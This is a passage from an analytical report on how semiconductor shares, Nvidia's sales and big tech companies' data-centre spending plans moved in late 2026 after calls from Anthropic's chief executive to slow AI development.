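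Nvidia's shares had also been falling before the essay appeared. Yicai puts the company's value at $5.55 trillion on 4 September and $5.08 trillion on 14 September, after falling by about $177 billion that day. It was therefore worth about $5.26 trillion on 11 September, the last trading day before the essay, which was about 5% less than a week earlier.

Even if the essay caused the whole 5.9% fall in the index, investors may not have thought a severe slowdown was likely. In the earlier example of slower growth, chipmakers' third-year sales are 58% below the forecast. If share prices move in proportion to those expected sales, a 5.9% fall means investors raised the probability of the slower path by about 10 percentage points. A 30% chance of a milder slowdown, with sales 20% below the forecast, would explain the fall equally well.

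### From the rebound to the autumn fall

Chip shares started to recover the next day. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that Nvidia was rising for a third session on 17 September, a day after the Federal Reserve raised rates by a quarter of a point. Bond yields had eased, and analysts were telling clients that the reasons for building data centres had not changed.

On 21 September the chip index rose 4.3% and the Nasdaq closed at a record, about 3% higher than before the essay. Investors quoted in Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) pointed to signs that spending on AI was still growing despite the safety warnings. Oil prices and bond yields also fell that day, so the rebound, like the sell-off, is hard to attribute to AI news alone.

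The bigger falls came later.

| Date in 2026 | Change in the PHLX chip index | Main reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −5.9% | Calls to slow AI, bond yields, an expected rate rise |
| 21 September | +4.3% | Signs of continued AI spending, lower yields and oil prices |
| 6 to 16 October | −15.7% over eight sessions | Interest rates, doubts about financing, CoreWeave's debt |
| 30 November | +2.7% | Praise for Alphabet's new model, strong economic data |
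| 4 December | −6.4% | A late Nvidia filing, OpenAI's missed revenue target |

The October slide was the index's longest run of daily losses since 2008. The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* attributes it to fears that higher interest rates would hold back data centre construction, and to unease about how companies would pay for it. CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its value in a week because investors worried about its $50 billion of debt.

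Technology shares fell again in November. The Nasdaq lost 3.8% over the month, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*美股收盤／AI股續彈、費半再漲2.7% 標普仍寫金融海嘯以來最差11月*). *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Business Times, 2026) links the wider market's decline to worries about Nvidia and other AI companies. At the end of the month Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's Huang about export controls, and the company promised to collect more information on where its chips were.

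The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell about 29% from 6 October to 30 November. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) puts it at 13,217.82 on 6 October. The fall was far bigger than the one on 14 September, and the reported causes have little to do with slowing AI development. They could still reduce orders, because a cloud firm that can't borrow cheaply will buy fewer chips whether or not labs slow down.

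### Chip shares after Amodei's second essay

Chip shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei published *Part 2* and announced the training delay. Nvidia gained 1.4%, and Anthropic rose 15.9% to $106.45. If investors had believed that a real delay at a leading lab meant fewer chips, chipmakers' share prices should have at least partly reflected that.

Plenty of other news could have hidden it. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives most weight to Alphabet, which rose 7.4% after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its new Gemini model among the best. Record online sales on Black Friday and a strong business survey also helped. Anthropic's shares had briefly fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so part of the jump was probably a recovery. Investors may also have made the same calculation as Lifland and decided that six weeks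 was too short to matter.

The chip index fell more on 4 December than it had on 14 September. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late, according to The Business Times. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

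The explanation for the shortfall is relevant to the fourth premise, that demand grows because models improve. According to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026), the Journal blamed much of the shortfall on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. The disappointing model seems to have held back OpenAI's sales, and shares in Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 9.5%. But Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the same day, so some of the customers OpenAI failed to win may have gone to Anthropic.

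After all this, the chip index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year, though about 16% below its close on 14 September.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's revenue kept rising. In August it forecast $108.0 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November it reported $115.8 billion, about 7% above the forecast, 20% more than in the previous quarter and 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that.

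Nvidia's November results are limited evidence against the September inference, because they rule out only an immediate collapse in which buyers refused deliveries or cancelled orders at short notice. Only the last six weeks of the quarter came after the essay, and customers had ordered the chips delivered in those weeks long before. If a cloud firm decided on 14 September that it needed fewer chips from late 2027, it would still accept the deliveries it had already agreed to, and the decision would not affect Nvidia's revenue for a year.

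Nvidia forecasts that revenue will grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028. This forecast is more vulnerable because orders placed after September could still affect the last months of that year. Yicai reports that the forecast lifted the shares by 8.7% on 27 August, more than two weeks before the essay. The forecast already assumed that growth would slow, so a drop from 103% to 70% would not be a sign of pacing.

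### The DeepSeek scare of January 2025

Investors had made a similar inference before. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. It had reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of the underlying model. Many investors reasoned that if good models were that cheap to train, labs would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Nvidia's percentage fall on 14 September 2026 was a fifth as large.

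Nvidia's sales went on growing:

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2025, the day before the fall | $39.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Revenue nearly trebled in 21 months. Anyone who sold Nvidia shares because they expected its sales to shrink was wrong about the sales.

The two scares differ, though. Cheaper models cut the cost of every task, which gave customers a reason to use more of them, whereas pacing cuts the cost of using AI only if the chips it frees reach the rental market and rents fall. DeepSeek's success also gave American labs a reason to spend more to stay ahead, and a coordinated slowdown would weaken that motive. Nobody knows how much Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had never released its model. The DeepSeek episode is a good reason to distrust a fall in share prices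 as a forecast of chip sales, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a real slowdown.

### Spending plans for 2027

By the time the hyperscalers published results in late October, they had had about six weeks to react to the essay. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their forecasts of 2026 spending at three points in the year. The table gives these forecasts in billions of dollars. January's figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

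| Month of forecast | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 | Over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, and the cause was a shortage of supply. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that some cloud firms had delivered capacity late. Microsoft expected part of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

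Spending plans for 2027 are vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and thinks its cloud business can grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a significant increase, which UDN puts at more than $300 billion, but its finance chief put off giving details until the next results.

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". That would be about 37% more than in 2026. In July, before the talk of slowing, UBS had forecast 25% growth for hyperscalers. The trillion is Fitzgerald's extrapolation, and the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies, but the companies' spending plans have at least not shrunk. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

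Some of the extra money will buy the same hardware at a higher price. Hood gave higher memory and storage prices as one reason Microsoft's spending would rise in early 2027. Spending in dollars can therefore grow faster than the number of chips, which is better for companies that sell memory than for Nvidia.

SpaceX plans one of the largest increases, even though its head publicly agreed with Amodei. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the company's planned investment at $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. If both figures hold, its capital expenditure will roughly triple in a year.

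Oracle is the exception, as it expects its capital expenditure to fall after peaking in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. According to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, it wants to pay for later growth with its own money instead of outside finance. The same article reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. These commitments are firmer than forecasts, but they are spread over several years and include energy as well as equipment.

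The four biggest operators lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their results, and Alphabet alone fell by 13%. Investors were reacting partly to the scale of spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, while a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Google's slowing search business and Amazon's weak forecast for holiday sales also worried investors. Six weeks earlier, in September, chip shares had fallen because hyperscalers might spend less. If investors keep objecting to high spending, hyperscalers' managers will have a reason to cut orders that is unrelated to safety, and a slowdown at the labs would make the cuts easier to defend.

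### New deals

Anthropic kept spending on data centers after its chief executive called for slower AI progress. The Financial Times reported in November that the company had agreed in late September to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators from OnePWR, a Texan equipment supplier. The generators should become available within two years. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*).

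The purchase makes sense only if Anthropic expects to need much more electricity, but it commits the company to very few chips. It costs $2 billion per gigawatt, while Nscale's contract, which includes chips and six years of service, costs about $98 billion per gigawatt, nearly fifty times as much. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), data centres take longest to arrange but cost less than the chips, so the company secures them early while "deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments until our specific compute needs are more certain". A lab that thought it might slow down could reasonably buy generators in September and decide on chips a year later.

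Other evidence suggests that Anthropic does not plan to shrink. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to two people who knew its plans. Much of the new capacity must come from contracts it signed before the essay. But the company kept raising money to pay for computing, and its November share sale brought in $81 billion, according to WPXI. That is more than the $70.7 billion it owes for computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027.

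Hut 8 (2026), a bitcoin-mining company that now also builds data centres, announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier models on 1 December, the day after *Part 2* appeared. The site has about 200 megawatts of power, and Hut 8 aims to finish the work in the second quarter of 2027. The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026) notes that the tenant can renew twice, for ten years each time.

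A frontier lab that expected to need less computing power would be unlikely to sign an 18-year lease. But the lease covers only a building and its power supply, at about $2 billion per gigawatt a year, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic will pay Nscale for a finished service. The tenant will have to spend far more on chips. It will probably need them by the middle of 2027 if the building opens on time, and it may have ordered them already.

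The closest thing to a cancellation is Anthropic's reported decision not to renew its lease on SpaceX's H200 chips, though Musk disputes this. Microsoft lowered its forecast because of late deliveries, and Oracle's planned cut is more than a year away.
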